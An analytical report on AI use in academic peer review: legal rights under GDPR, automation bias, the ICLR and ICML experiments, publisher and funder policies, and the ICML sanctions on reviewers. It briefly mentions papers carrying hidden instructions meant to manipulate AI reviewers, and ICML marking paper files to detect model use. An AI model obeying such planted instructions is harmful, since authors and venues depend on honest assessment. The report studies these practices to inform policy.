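Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights are close to what a rejected author needs, but no court appears to have decided whether Article 22 covers a rejected paper or grant application.

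The GDPR applies only to personal data. A review of a paper may be about its authors even when the paper is about galaxies. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. A review of a named author's paper looks similar to those comments.

It is less clear when a decision is solely automated. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, so a routine signature should not be enough to avoid Article 22. The Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. Banks made the final decisions on loans, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, a model's score could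 count as the decision if an editor nearly always followed it, but an AI review that the editor weighed against two human ones probably would not.

A court would also have to find that the rejection had a significant effect. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Losing a grant that pays someone's salary seems comparable. Rejection from one conference is a weaker case because the author can submit the paper elsewhere, although it can still affect who gets a job. The GDPR also requires member states to make exemptions for academic expression where these are needed to protect freedom of expression. It is unsettled whether they would cover a journal's editorial decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, which adds to the uncertainty.

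The EU AI Act probably helps authors less. It imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk, and its list of these includes assessing students and deciding on hiring and promotion, but does not mention publication or research grants. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions applies only to uses on that list. A conference that uses a model only to select papers therefore appears to fall outside these rules, while a university that used one to rank job candidates by their papers would probably fall within them. Public grants are harder to classify because the list also covers essential public benefits and services, though it is doubtful that research funding counts as one.

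## Does adding a human reviewer or editor remove the risks?

Most guidance on AI in peer review tries to manage its risks by giving a person the final say. Dore, Merola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity*, propose a typical version for medical journals. A model screens submissions and drafts a checklist, experts correct what it produces, and no decision relies on the model alone. They have not tested this, and they warn that people may check the output only superficially. How much this arrangement protects against the risks depends on whether the person judges the paper or only approves the model's judgement.

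### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's judgment toward a number or opinion one has already seen, and it can affect even someone who does check. For example, a reviewer who would have given a paper 4 out of 10 may see that a model gave it 7, disagree, and settle on 5.

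*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, measured automation bias and anchoring separately. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI prediction. The experimenters counted automation bias when a participant's first estimate was right but the AI's prediction and the participant's final estimate were both wrong. They divided the number of these cases by the total number of AI-assisted estimates. They defined anchoring as a systematic shift from the participant's first estimate towards the AI's.

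A low rate of automation bias doesn't necessarily mean that people are careful. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 papers with a model's help. In ten cases the reviewer is right at first and the model is wrong, and in four of these the reviewer adopts the model's judgment. The rate is 4% of all papers, but the model misleads the reviewer in 40% of the cases where it could.

Anchoring on a model's assessment can improve a reviewer's judgement if the assessment contains relevant information the reviewer lacks. It does harm when people move just as far towards a wrong assessment as towards a right one. A venue can measure either effect only if it records what the person thought before seeing the model's assessment.

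### What a supervisor needs

Human supervision takes time, and venues are short of it. ICML 2026 had about 14 papers for every area chair. Reading them all, at four hours each, would take 57 hours. Among ICML reviewers who used a model, 76.3% told Kim and colleagues that it had saved them time. Saving time on wording does no harm, but a reviewer who saves time by not reading the paper can't supervise the model.

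A human supervisor can quickly check a specific criticism, but to catch a flaw the model missed, the supervisor has to search the paper as a reviewer would. Human reviewers often fail at this. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

Expertise matters because a supervisor can also overrule a model that is right. Suppose a model reaches the right verdict on 80 of 100 papers. If the supervisor corrects 30% of the wrong verdicts (6 of 20) but reverses 10% of the right ones (8 of 80), 78 verdicts end up right, fewer than the model achieved alone. With a model this accurate, a supervisor improves the results only by overruling wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate of right ones.

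The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a human supervisor to improve its work. King and Worthington found that a recent model wrote better comments than well-paid experts, so some supervisors may already make a model's comments worse. Models are much weaker at verdicts, where an expert has more to add.

To avoid anchoring on the model's opinion, the supervisor should read the paper and note their own first. In the AAAI-26 pilot, AAAI hid the AI review from reviewers until the authors' response period, after they had written their own reviews. It did not do the same for the senior committee members who chose which papers advanced.

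Finally, the supervisor needs to be able to overrule the model in practice. An editor who has to justify disagreeing with the model, but not agreeing with it, has an incentive to agree.

### AI feedback at ICLR 2025

At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how reviewers respond to AI feedback, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews in one group for feedback, half in another and all in the third. In total they selected 22,467 reviews and sent feedback on 18,946 of them. Most of the others needed none.

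The feedback came about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 each suggested improvements, and further copies merged the suggestions, removed inaccurate or trivial ones and formatted the rest. The system checked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not add its own criticisms. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

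| Outcome | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average change in review length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score during the discussion with authors | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The feedback made no statistically significant difference to acceptance or average scores. Since 9.4% of reviewers updated their reviews without feedback, perhaps a third of the updates in the feedback group would have happened anyway.

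The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Over the whole experiment, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions.

In this experiment, the reviewers had already read and scored the paper, and the model commented only on their reviews, which is nearly the opposite of humans supervising a model's judgement. The experiment shows that a model can help reviewers write more clearly without noticeably changing which papers are accepted. It didn't test whether reviewers would resist a wrong verdict, because the model gave no verdicts. The reviewers' low rate of adopting the suggestions isn't evidence of careful checking either,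 as some of them may not have read the suggestions.

In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, which may mean they were harder to mislead, were harder to help, or had less to fix. One reviewer who made no changes suggested that "it might be because of laziness". On average, the reviewers did not feel less accountable for their reviews. The sample was small, and about three quarters of respondents were master's or PhD students.

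### Do reviewers who use models give different scores?

Early evidence suggested that AI assistance influences acceptance decisions even when a human reviewer is involved. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025), first circulated in 2024, studied reviews from ICLR 2024. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, papers that received an AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than similar papers that did not, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. Russo and colleagues had to infer from the text which reviewers had used a model, and reviewers who chose to use one may already have been more generous. The models of that time were also much weaker than today's.

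Sharma and colleagues compared reviews that people wrote with a model's help to reviews that GPT-4o wrote alone. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7 on a ten-point scale. Its scores for ICLR 2025 papers without detected AI assistance were on average 1.62 points higher than human reviewers' scores. The gap was 0.24 points when people at ICLR 2024 and 2025 wrote reviews with a model's help. Their scores also distinguished good papers from bad ones better than GPT-4o's did.

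Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the reviewers had used their models, so their comparison doesn't establish that human supervision removes 85% of the leniency. Some reviewers may have lowered the model's score. Others may have reached their own verdict and used the model only to write it up, which left no machine judgement to correct. The comparison does show that reviewers using AI produced much better scores than GPT-4o alone, whatever the reason.

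Even with a human reviewer involved, the scores in AI-assisted reviews were less informative than those in other reviews. At one conference, they agreed with the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for other reviews.

Baumann and colleagues found a larger gap at ICLR 2026 between human reviews and reviews that people had submitted under their own responsibility but a detector classed as fully AI-generated. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82.2% of the time in the human reviews, but only 71.0% in the AI-generated ones. Human reviews may predict decisions better partly because most papers have more of them, so they influence the decision more and their average is less noisy. Still, the AI-generated scores were less informative than the human ones, although people had taken responsibility for the reviews.

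Random assignment avoids the bias that can arise when reviewers choose for themselves whether to use models. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who were willing to work under either of the conference's two rules, placing 1,008 under a complete ban on models and 912 under a permissive rule that allowed limited use. Across 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. In a separate comparison of randomly assigned papers, the conference accepted 27.0% of those under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive rule.

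Allowing limited use of language models had almost no effect on average, but many reviewers disobeyed the rules, which made the two groups more alike. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive rule, a gap of about 13 percentage points. If the rule changed only 13% of reviews, an effect of about half a point on those reviews would still fit the data, because the average difference had a margin of error of about 0.07 points (0.07 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.5). Even the permissive rule banned reviewers from asking a model to assess the paper, so the experiment wasn't designed to test people who supervise a model's verdict.

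### Area chairs and meta-reviews

An area chair could catch what a reviewer missed, but area chairs use models too. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025 showed substantial AI assistance. Among papers with similar review scores, those with an AI-assisted meta-review were more likely to be accepted. If a paper without one had a 50% chance of acceptance, a similar paper with one had a chance of about 55%.

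GPT-4o erred in the other direction when it wrote the meta-reviews alone. Given the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. Following its recommendations would have meant rejecting the other 63. The area chairs who used models were evidently not just copying recommendations like these, though they may have used different models or instructions. Their acceptance rate may also have been higher because lenient area chairs are more likely to use models, or because area chairs use models mainly to write up easy acceptances.

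At ICML 2026, 75 of the 160 area chairs in Kim and colleagues' survey had used a model. Of the 72 who described how, 45.8% had used it to combine the reviewers' views, but only 16.7% had used it to understand papers. An area chair who reads only a model's summary of the reviews would have trouble noticing that a model also wrote one of them. A reviewer and an area chair could then both handle a paper without reading it.

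### Do reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

Baumann and colleagues list this as an open question, and no published experiment seems to have answered it for peer review. A direct test would be to give reviewers AI reviews containing known mistakes, then count how many mistakes they corrected, how many they left in and how often they rejected a correct criticism.

The evidence so far comes mainly from reviewers' own accounts. In the ICML survey, 83.7% of those who used a model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but only 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in the reviews they submitted. One reviewer admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". The true figures may be worse, because the survey excluded people whom ICML had caught breaking its rules, and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented. Kim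 and colleagues did not ask reviewers who worked without a model whether they stood behind their claims, so there is no baseline.

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 could provide better evidence. For each paper, the conference randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without a model, consult one freely with little guidance, or consult one with more structured guidance. Reviewers and authors had to consent. The model ran inside the conference's reviewing system, which logged every exchange, and area chairs assessed the reviews without knowing how the reviewers had worked. The organisers do not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

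The logs could show whether reviewers questioned the model or asked it for a verdict and repeated the answer. The area chairs' ratings will be harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues found that area chairs tended to rate longer reviews higher, and in an earlier NeurIPS experiment, people preferred reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information. The organisers also haven't said that they planted any mistakes, so a reviewer could pass on a false criticism without anyone noticing.

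Venues might try to save human time by having a second model check the first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that models can anchor too. A model assessed all the review comments on a paper in a single conversation, and in one case it misunderstood what the paper was about and then couldn't properly assess comments on the paper's actual content. Assessing each comment in a new conversation would probably help, but a second model may still share some of the first one's blind spots.

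### Which concerns does supervision reduce?

Human supervision helps most with accountability, because a person who has read the paper can answer to the author for the judgement. This is a reason to have a supervisor even if the model is more accurate than the person.

Human supervision helps less with bias. A supervisor who sees one paper at a time can't tell that a score of 6.0 would have been 6.4 with a different university on the title page. Finding that bias requires an audit of many papers. Forming an opinion before seeing the model's score limits the damage but may not remove it. If the model takes off 0.4 points and the supervisor moves a third of the way towards its score, the author still loses about 0.13 points. If supervisors at many venues consult the same model, they will all move in the same direction.

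Human supervision can't restore a paper's confidentiality once somebody has uploaded it. The NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers to share submitted code with unsanctioned LLMs, and a reviewer who breaks this rule can't undo the breach by checking the model's answer.

### When does supervision become nominal?

Supervision is nominal if the reviewer or editor would have approved any judgement the model made. This can happen because they have too many papers to approve, don't know the field, see only the model's summary or can't realistically reject its judgement. It can also happen to a conscientious expert who has stopped expecting the model to make mistakes.

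If an editor rarely overrules the model, that is a warning sign of inattention but not proof. An editor who overrules 1% of a model's reviews may be inattentive, or the model may be very good. A venue could test this by adding one false criticism to each of 20 AI reviews the editor checks, then removing any the editor misses before they affect a decision. If the editor catches 18, the low rate probably reflects a good model, but if the editor catches only two, supervision is nominal, even if a person has signed every decision.

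## What do the rules say, and can they be enforced?

Most journals, conferences and funders with a policy on AI reviewing want a person to judge the paper, but they disagree about how else a reviewer may use a model. Some ban models, some allow them if the reviewer discloses it, some allow only approved tools, and some supply a model themselves. These rules protect different things. A ban on uploading manuscripts, for example, protects confidentiality, but a reviewer can obey it and still write a careless review.

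Rules on reviewers' use of generative AI are fairly new. When *Death of a reviewer or death of peer review integrity* appeared in 2024, most large publishers' policies did not cover the practice, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, had no guidelines on it.

### Bans

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has one of the strictest rules. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) forbids reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. The main reason is confidentiality, since a model needs detailed information from an application to criticise it, and NIH cannot guarantee where that information will end up. Reviewers must sign an agreement to comply, but can request an exception for accessibility technology. NIH reminded researchers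 of the ban in *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

According to SSTI, NIH officials have warned that a reviewer who breaches confidentiality could lose the role, be suspended or debarred across the US government, or face civil or criminal action. The officials also worried that a model would replace the original thinking for which NIH chooses its reviewers, a concern about quality that would remain even if the tool were perfectly secure.

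A ban doesn't guarantee that each application gets much human attention. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027, already above the record of 33,640 set in May 2026. To cope, most review committees will discuss only 30% to 35% of their applications, instead of the usual rate of about half. Three assigned reviewers will still write critiques of every application.

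The journal *Science* forbids all use of generative AI in peer review, according to Hoch's *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025). Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, notes that PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use it for some tasks, such as translating or editing their own comments.

### Permission with disclosure

The ICMJE, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (its update notice lists the changes). The 2024 version, which Bozkurt quotes, told reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI. Under the new text, reviewers can instead follow the journal's published policy, which every journal should have. Reviewers should disclose which tool they used and why, and make sure the content is valid. These duties mainly concern responsibility, and the ICMJE doesn't explicitly forbid a review written wholly by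 a model, which leaves much to each journal.

The new text is also unclear about who can allow a reviewer to upload a manuscript to a service that can't assure confidentiality. The section for reviewers lets the journal decide. But ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* and the general principles in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* both require the authors' explicit permission. Asking the authors fits better with the ICMJE's view that a manuscript is its authors' private property.

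COPE has advised using AI only alongside human decision-making since its early work on AI, which led to a discussion document in 2021. In *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review*, Vicario (2026) complains that COPE still hasn't given reviewers clear, practical guidance on what they can and cannot do with AI. Vicario directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, which offers reviewers its own AI platform and so has an interest in looser rules.

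Elsevier combines disclosure with tight limits on use. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, lets reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of a report or to search for background literature. They must use a "private" tool, one that doesn't share their text, learn from it or keep it longer than the service requires. They must not upload any part of the manuscript, even to a private tool, because this would share unpublished research with a third party. The policy also warns that models may reach wrong or biased conclusions and tells reviewers to make the assessment themselves.

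Reviewers may find it hard to follow all of these rules at once. Elsevier forbids entering any information from the manuscript into an AI tool, but a useful review describes the paper's methods and findings. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains that reviewers can have AI polish a report only if it contains no confidential content from the manuscript. For most detailed reports, they would have to remove the details first and put them back afterwards.

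Disclosure also depends on honesty. Elsevier suggests that reviewers name the tool, explain why they used it, and state that they edited the output as needed and take full responsibility. A reviewer who never opened the paper could paste in the same statement. The editor would know whom to blame if something went wrong, but not whether anyone had checked the model's judgement.

### Approved tools only

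In its *Notice to Research Community* (2023), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) prohibits reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to a generative AI tool it hasn't approved, because it treats anything entered into a tool outside its own firewall as entering the public domain. A reviewer who breaks the rule violates a signed confidentiality pledge.

*NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* (Taylor, 2023) reports that NSF had not approved any tools when the rule began, so in practice the rule banned uploads. Unlike NIH's ban, however, it would not stop a reviewer from having a tool write the whole critique if NSF approved that tool. The rule would then protect the applicant's ideas without ensuring that a person had judged them.

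### Tools supplied by the venue

Some publishers restrict reviewers' use of AI while developing AI tools of their own. Hoch acknowledges that this may look hypocritical, but argues that a journal can run a tool in a controlled environment that keeps confidential text out of training data. Elsevier already gives editors private tools that suggest reviewers, match papers to journals and detect duplicate submissions. According to Panda, it is now also building AI into its systems for reviewers.

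A tool chosen by the venue is easier to secure and test than whatever chatbot a reviewer uses. AAAI-26 went furthest in this direction by giving every paper in full review an official AI review. A venue that supplies the model is responsible for the model's faults, so it needs rules for its own conduct as well as its reviewers'. Elsevier's policy, for example, reserves the final decision for a human editor.

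### What 53 journal editors agreed on

In early 2026, editors of anaesthesia and pain journals published RULE-AP, an unusually systematic attempt to agree on rules. *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship* (De Cassai, Dost and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements anonymously over several rounds and the organisers revise the wording between rounds. The organisers invited the editors-in-chief of all 147 eligible journals. Fifty-three agreed to take part, and eight of them sent a delegate.

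The organisers turned the answers to an open-ended first round into 61 statements. Participants then rated each one from 1 to 9 for how appropriate or important it was. A statement reached "strong consensus" if its median rating was at least 8, at least 80% of participants gave it 7 or more, and the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than 1.5 points. Ordinary consensus required a median of at least 7, ratings of 7 or more from 70% of participants, and a span of no more than 2 points for the middle half. After three rounds, 59 statements had passed.

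The editors reached strong consensus that:

- peer review reports generated by LLMs are unacceptable because they breach confidentiality;
- only secure systems approved by the journal should process confidential manuscripts;
- editors should not base decisions about novelty, impact or acceptance on content generated by an LLM;
- editors and reviewers should disclose any use of LLMs in assessing a paper.

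They were less united about some milder uses. For example, they reached only ordinary consensus that reviewers may use a model to improve the language of their reports, and that a journal-approved model may summarise manuscripts to help with triage.

In their statement, the editors reject AI-generated reports on grounds of confidentiality, but a report need not breach confidentiality if it is written by a secure system that the journal has approved. An objection to such a report needs a different reason, such as the model's errors or the lack of a person who can answer for the judgement. De Cassai and colleagues discuss both problems elsewhere.

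RULE-AP shows what a group of editors considers acceptable, but does not test whether their rules would improve reviews. De Cassai and colleagues acknowledge that the panel included no specialists in AI or ethics and that nearly two thirds of the eligible journals did not take part.

The table compares RULE-AP with the written rules of the two US funders, the ICMJE and Elsevier.

| | Can a reviewer upload the submission? | Can a model write the review? | Must the reviewer disclose AI use? | Main concerns |
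|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | No | No | Only accessibility tools, in advance | Confidentiality |
| NSF | Only to approved tools | Not addressed | Not addressed | Confidentiality |
| ICMJE | Only with assured confidentiality or permission | Depends on the journal | Yes | Confidentiality, responsibility |
| Elsevier | No | No | Yes, except basic language checks | Confidentiality, responsibility, quality |
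| RULE-AP | Only to secure, journal-approved systems | No | Yes | Confidentiality, responsibility |

### Two policies at one conference: ICML 2026

ICML 2026 tried to satisfy both supporters and opponents of AI reviewing by running two policies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers first surveyed ICML 2025 reviewers. In the survey closest to the final design, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule. About half would require the ban for their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so these figures are rough, but they show that any single rule would have displeased many people.

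Policy A banned any use of LLMs in reviewing. Under Policy B, reviewers could use a model to understand the paper and related work, and to polish a review they had written. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline or a full review. The organisers allowed polishing because about 70% of respondents said they were likely to use a model for it, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

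Policy B also prohibited model-written summaries, because the organisers wanted to keep human assessment central. A reviewer could therefore ask a model to explain a paper's method but not to summarise the paper, although the two answers might be much the same. A reviewer could easily break this rule without noticing, and the organisers would have little chance of detecting it.

Authors stated whether their paper required Policy A or could go to reviewers under Policy B. Reviewers stated which policy they wanted, and ICML matched papers with compatible reviewers. Each reviewer followed one policy for all the papers they reviewed. To have enough reviewers for Policy A, ICML required anyone who demanded it for their own paper to be willing to follow it when reviewing. Everyone assigned to Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable.

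This arrangement gave authors more control than most rules do, since they could refuse to have their papers put into a model. If they agreed, reviewers could upload the paper only to a "privacy-compliant" service, one that did not train on the text and kept it only for a limited time. Institutional subscriptions, models run on a reviewer's own computers and consumer accounts with training turned off all counted. The organisers admitted that this was an oversimplification. A consumer account with training turned off may still keep chats for some time. The organisers also admitted they could not realistically check which service a reviewer had used.

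### The sanctions of March 2026

In March 2026, ICML announced that it had caught reviewers who had used LLMs despite being assigned to Policy A, which prohibited it. The organisers had marked the files of submitted papers to reveal LLM use. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they detected 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. A person checked every flagged review before ICML acted.

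ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, together with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews had broken the rule. For each submission, authors had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer" for the conference. The harshest penalty was to reject the submission if that person was caught breaking the rule. ICML rejected 497 papers this way, about 2% of all submissions, linked to 398 reviewers.

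The organisers calculated a one-in-10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged any review written under Policy A. This figure covers all of those reviews together, so it is a much stronger assurance than a one-in-10,000 error rate for each review. But a flag shows only that the reviewer used a model at some point. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who had read the paper closely and then asked a model to tidy the review could have received the same penalty as one who had not read the paper.

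Enforcement also burdened people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to find replacements for the deleted reviews, and some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews. The organisers expected that some reviewers whose own papers had been rejected would stop responding, which would harm the researchers whose papers they had been assigned.

### Was it fair to the co-authors?

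The reviewers have little ground for complaint. They had agreed not to use a model, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also warned that the conference might reject all of a reviewer's submissions, regardless of merit, if the reviewer broke the LLM policy. ICML rejected only the papers for which the offender was the nominated reviewer.

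The penalty is harder to justify to the other authors. A doctoral student may have spent a year on a paper and lost the chance to present it because a co-author broke a rule while reviewing somebody else's work. The student could not have prevented this, since reviews are confidential and co-authors normally don't see each other's.

A defender of the penalty could reply that the authors owed the conference a review in return for having their own paper reviewed, and that the group member they nominated did not do it as agreed. If the penalty fell only on the reviewer, a group could nominate someone with little to lose. A weak penalty might also deter few people when most violations go undetected.

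This explains why a conference may treat reviewing as a group's duty, but it doesn't justify rejecting the group's paper. ICML also rejects papers that contain hidden instructions to manipulate a model, even if some authors did not know about them. Such a paper is part of the misconduct, and accepting it might reward the manipulation. When a reviewer breaks the LLM policy, the reviewer's own paper is not part of the misconduct, and rejecting it may deprive readers of good work.

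ICML could have let the innocent co-authors nominate a replacement reviewer and barred the offender from submitting papers the following year. This would have put most of the burden on the person who broke the rule, although finding hundreds of replacements midway through a review cycle would have been difficult. If a conference wants to hold all authors responsible, it should at least ask each of them to agree to this when they submit, so they can choose their reviewer carefully.

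### Punishing bad reviews instead of AI use: ICLR 2026

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. After complaints about AI-generated reviews in November 2025, ICLR used AI-text detectors to find suspicious reviews and asked area chairs and senior area chairs to examine them. Authors could also report poor reviews confidentially, with evidence. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references faced penalties, including the rejection of their own papers.

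ICLR took a similar approach to papers, announcing that it would reject any whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. Because detectors can be wrong, it would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

ICLR's approach focuses more on harm to the author than ICML's does. An invented reference is a fault whoever wrote it, and anyone can check whether the reference exists. The penalty also applies to reviewers who write false reviews without using a model. But a penalized reviewer's innocent co-authors can still lose their papers, as at ICML.

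Requiring reviewers to disclose their use of a model and accept responsibility for the review doesn't guarantee that a person judged the work. This approach works poorly for reviews that are plausible but shallow, because a model can misjudge a paper's importance without inventing a reference or making a claim that is easy to disprove. A reviewer could disclose the model, accept responsibility and submit the model's verdict without reading the paper, and an area chair might find no evidence of a violation.

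### False accusations and undetected use

Most journals and conferences don't mark their files, so they have to judge from the text whether a model wrote a review. At an ethics session of the Council of Science Editors, Paul Graham Fisher, a journal editor and member of COPE's council, said it is nearly impossible to identify AI-generated text definitively (Science Editor, 2025).

*Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains why a low average error rate doesn't protect every reviewer. A detector that looks for stylistic features may repeatedly flag the same person by mistake because they happen to write in that style. People's writing also changes as they read more model-generated text, so reviews from before chatbots become a worse standard of comparison every year.

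A large conference could wrongly accuse many reviewers even if its detector rarely makes mistakes. If it received 60,000 human-written reviews and the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it could accuse up to 60 innocent reviewers. Asking an area chair to check the flags would help only if the chair had something to look for besides style, such as a false claim about the paper.

Many rules let reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to generate one. Detectors often confuse the two, so they can't always show whether a reviewer broke such a rule. The ICML organisers knew that allowing polishing under Policy B would rule out certain detection tools.

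At venues that act only on strong evidence, undetected use is probably a much larger problem than false accusation. ICML's detection method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and the organisers acknowledged that reviewers could easily avoid it and that it might catch only the most careless cases. The 506 reviewers it caught were 2.8% of all ICML reviewers, and would be 11% of those under Policy A even if only a quarter of reviewers were under that policy. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents under Policy A did not say they had complied.

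### What reviewers report doing

In 2025, the publisher Frontiers carried out the best-known survey of reviewers' behaviour, with answers from about 1,600 academics in 111 countries. More than half had used AI while reviewing, and nearly a quarter had increased their use over the past year, according to Briefly's *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*. These figures don't show how many broke a rule, because many journals let reviewers use AI to improve the wording of a review, and this counts as use. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer.

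Frontiers concludes that policy has to catch up with practice. In April 2026 it issued guidance for authors, editors and reviewers that was meant to replace simple lists of allowed and forbidden uses (Library Learning Space, 2026). Vicario argues that bans don't stop reviewers from using AI and only make them hide it. Bozkurt similarly warns that relying on detection encourages people to hide their use.

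The experience at ICML suggests that more permissive rules don't prevent prohibited use of models. Reviewers there could choose Policy B, which allowed some uses of models, yet hundreds of those who accepted a ban instead still broke it. More than a third of the reviewers surveyed under Policy B also reported a prohibited use. Some people will apparently break whichever rule they are given, perhaps because they are short of time or because asking a model for a paper's weaknesses is so easy.

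A rule also isn't wrong just because many people break it. A reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript may harm its authors, no matter how many other reviewers do the same. Widespread violation is a better reason to change how venues enforce the rule, or to give reviewers a safe tool and fewer papers, than to stop protecting confidentiality.

### Who enforces the rules against a venue?

Nearly all these penalties apply to reviewers. A venue or funder that lets a model decide does not break any reviewer's pledge, and often no outside body can stop it.

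In 2023, UKRI and other British funders issued a joint statement telling reviewers not to put confidential applications into generative AI tools or use the tools to develop their critiques. In September 2026, UKRI (2026) announced changes to its grant assessment, partly to speed up decisions and partly to respond to generative AI. That same month, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half of the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity research call before any person saw them.

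A model rejected applications for research funding without human supervision in a call for which CRANE was responsible. After a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). The applicants got a second look within weeks because the rejections had become public and enough people objected. An applicant who doesn't know that a model made the decision can't object in this way. Rules that require reviewers to disclose their use of AI should therefore be matched by rules that require venues to tell applicants, before they apply, whether a model can reject them and whom they can ask to reconsider.

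## When would unsupervised judgement be acceptable?

Unsupervised judgement is easiest to defend when somebody can check the model's output, mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, and the author has agreed to the arrangement. A tool that flags missing references for authors meets these conditions, but a system that rejects grant applications before anyone has read them does not. People disagree about the many uses between these two, partly because they expect different things of future models and partly because they disagree about whether authors are owed anything beyond accuracy.

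### The case for letting models judge

King and Worthington begin by listing many faults in human peer review. Reviewers often disagree, miss major errors, resist unorthodox findings and show bias towards certain authors, topics and methods. Reviewing also takes a lot of researchers' time, and authors wait months for the result. Turner and two colleagues proposed AI as a partial remedy for overloaded peer review. They revised their paper in less than a week, but it has now spent more than six months in review because at least one reviewer was unavailable or didn't respond.

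The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, made a related argument in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2026. In Turner's summary, Bloom wants to compare AI with the median reviewer, who is tired and overburdened, because that is the reviewer most authors would otherwise get. Bloom proposed asking researchers and editors in different fields to compare human and AI reviews of the same papers. King and Worthington's experiment made a similar comparison against a higher standard, since its human reviewers were well paid and carefully chosen. In *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, Kohane expects AI reviewing to spread rapidly and to produce high-quality reviews. He edits NEJM AI, the journal with a fast track that combines human and AI review.

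If models became better judges than people, keeping human judges would harm some researchers. Suppose human judges wrongly reject 25% of good papers and a model would wrongly reject 15%. For every 1,000 good papers, the human judges would reject 100 more than the model. Researchers who lost out this way could fairly ask how they benefit from having a person judge their work.

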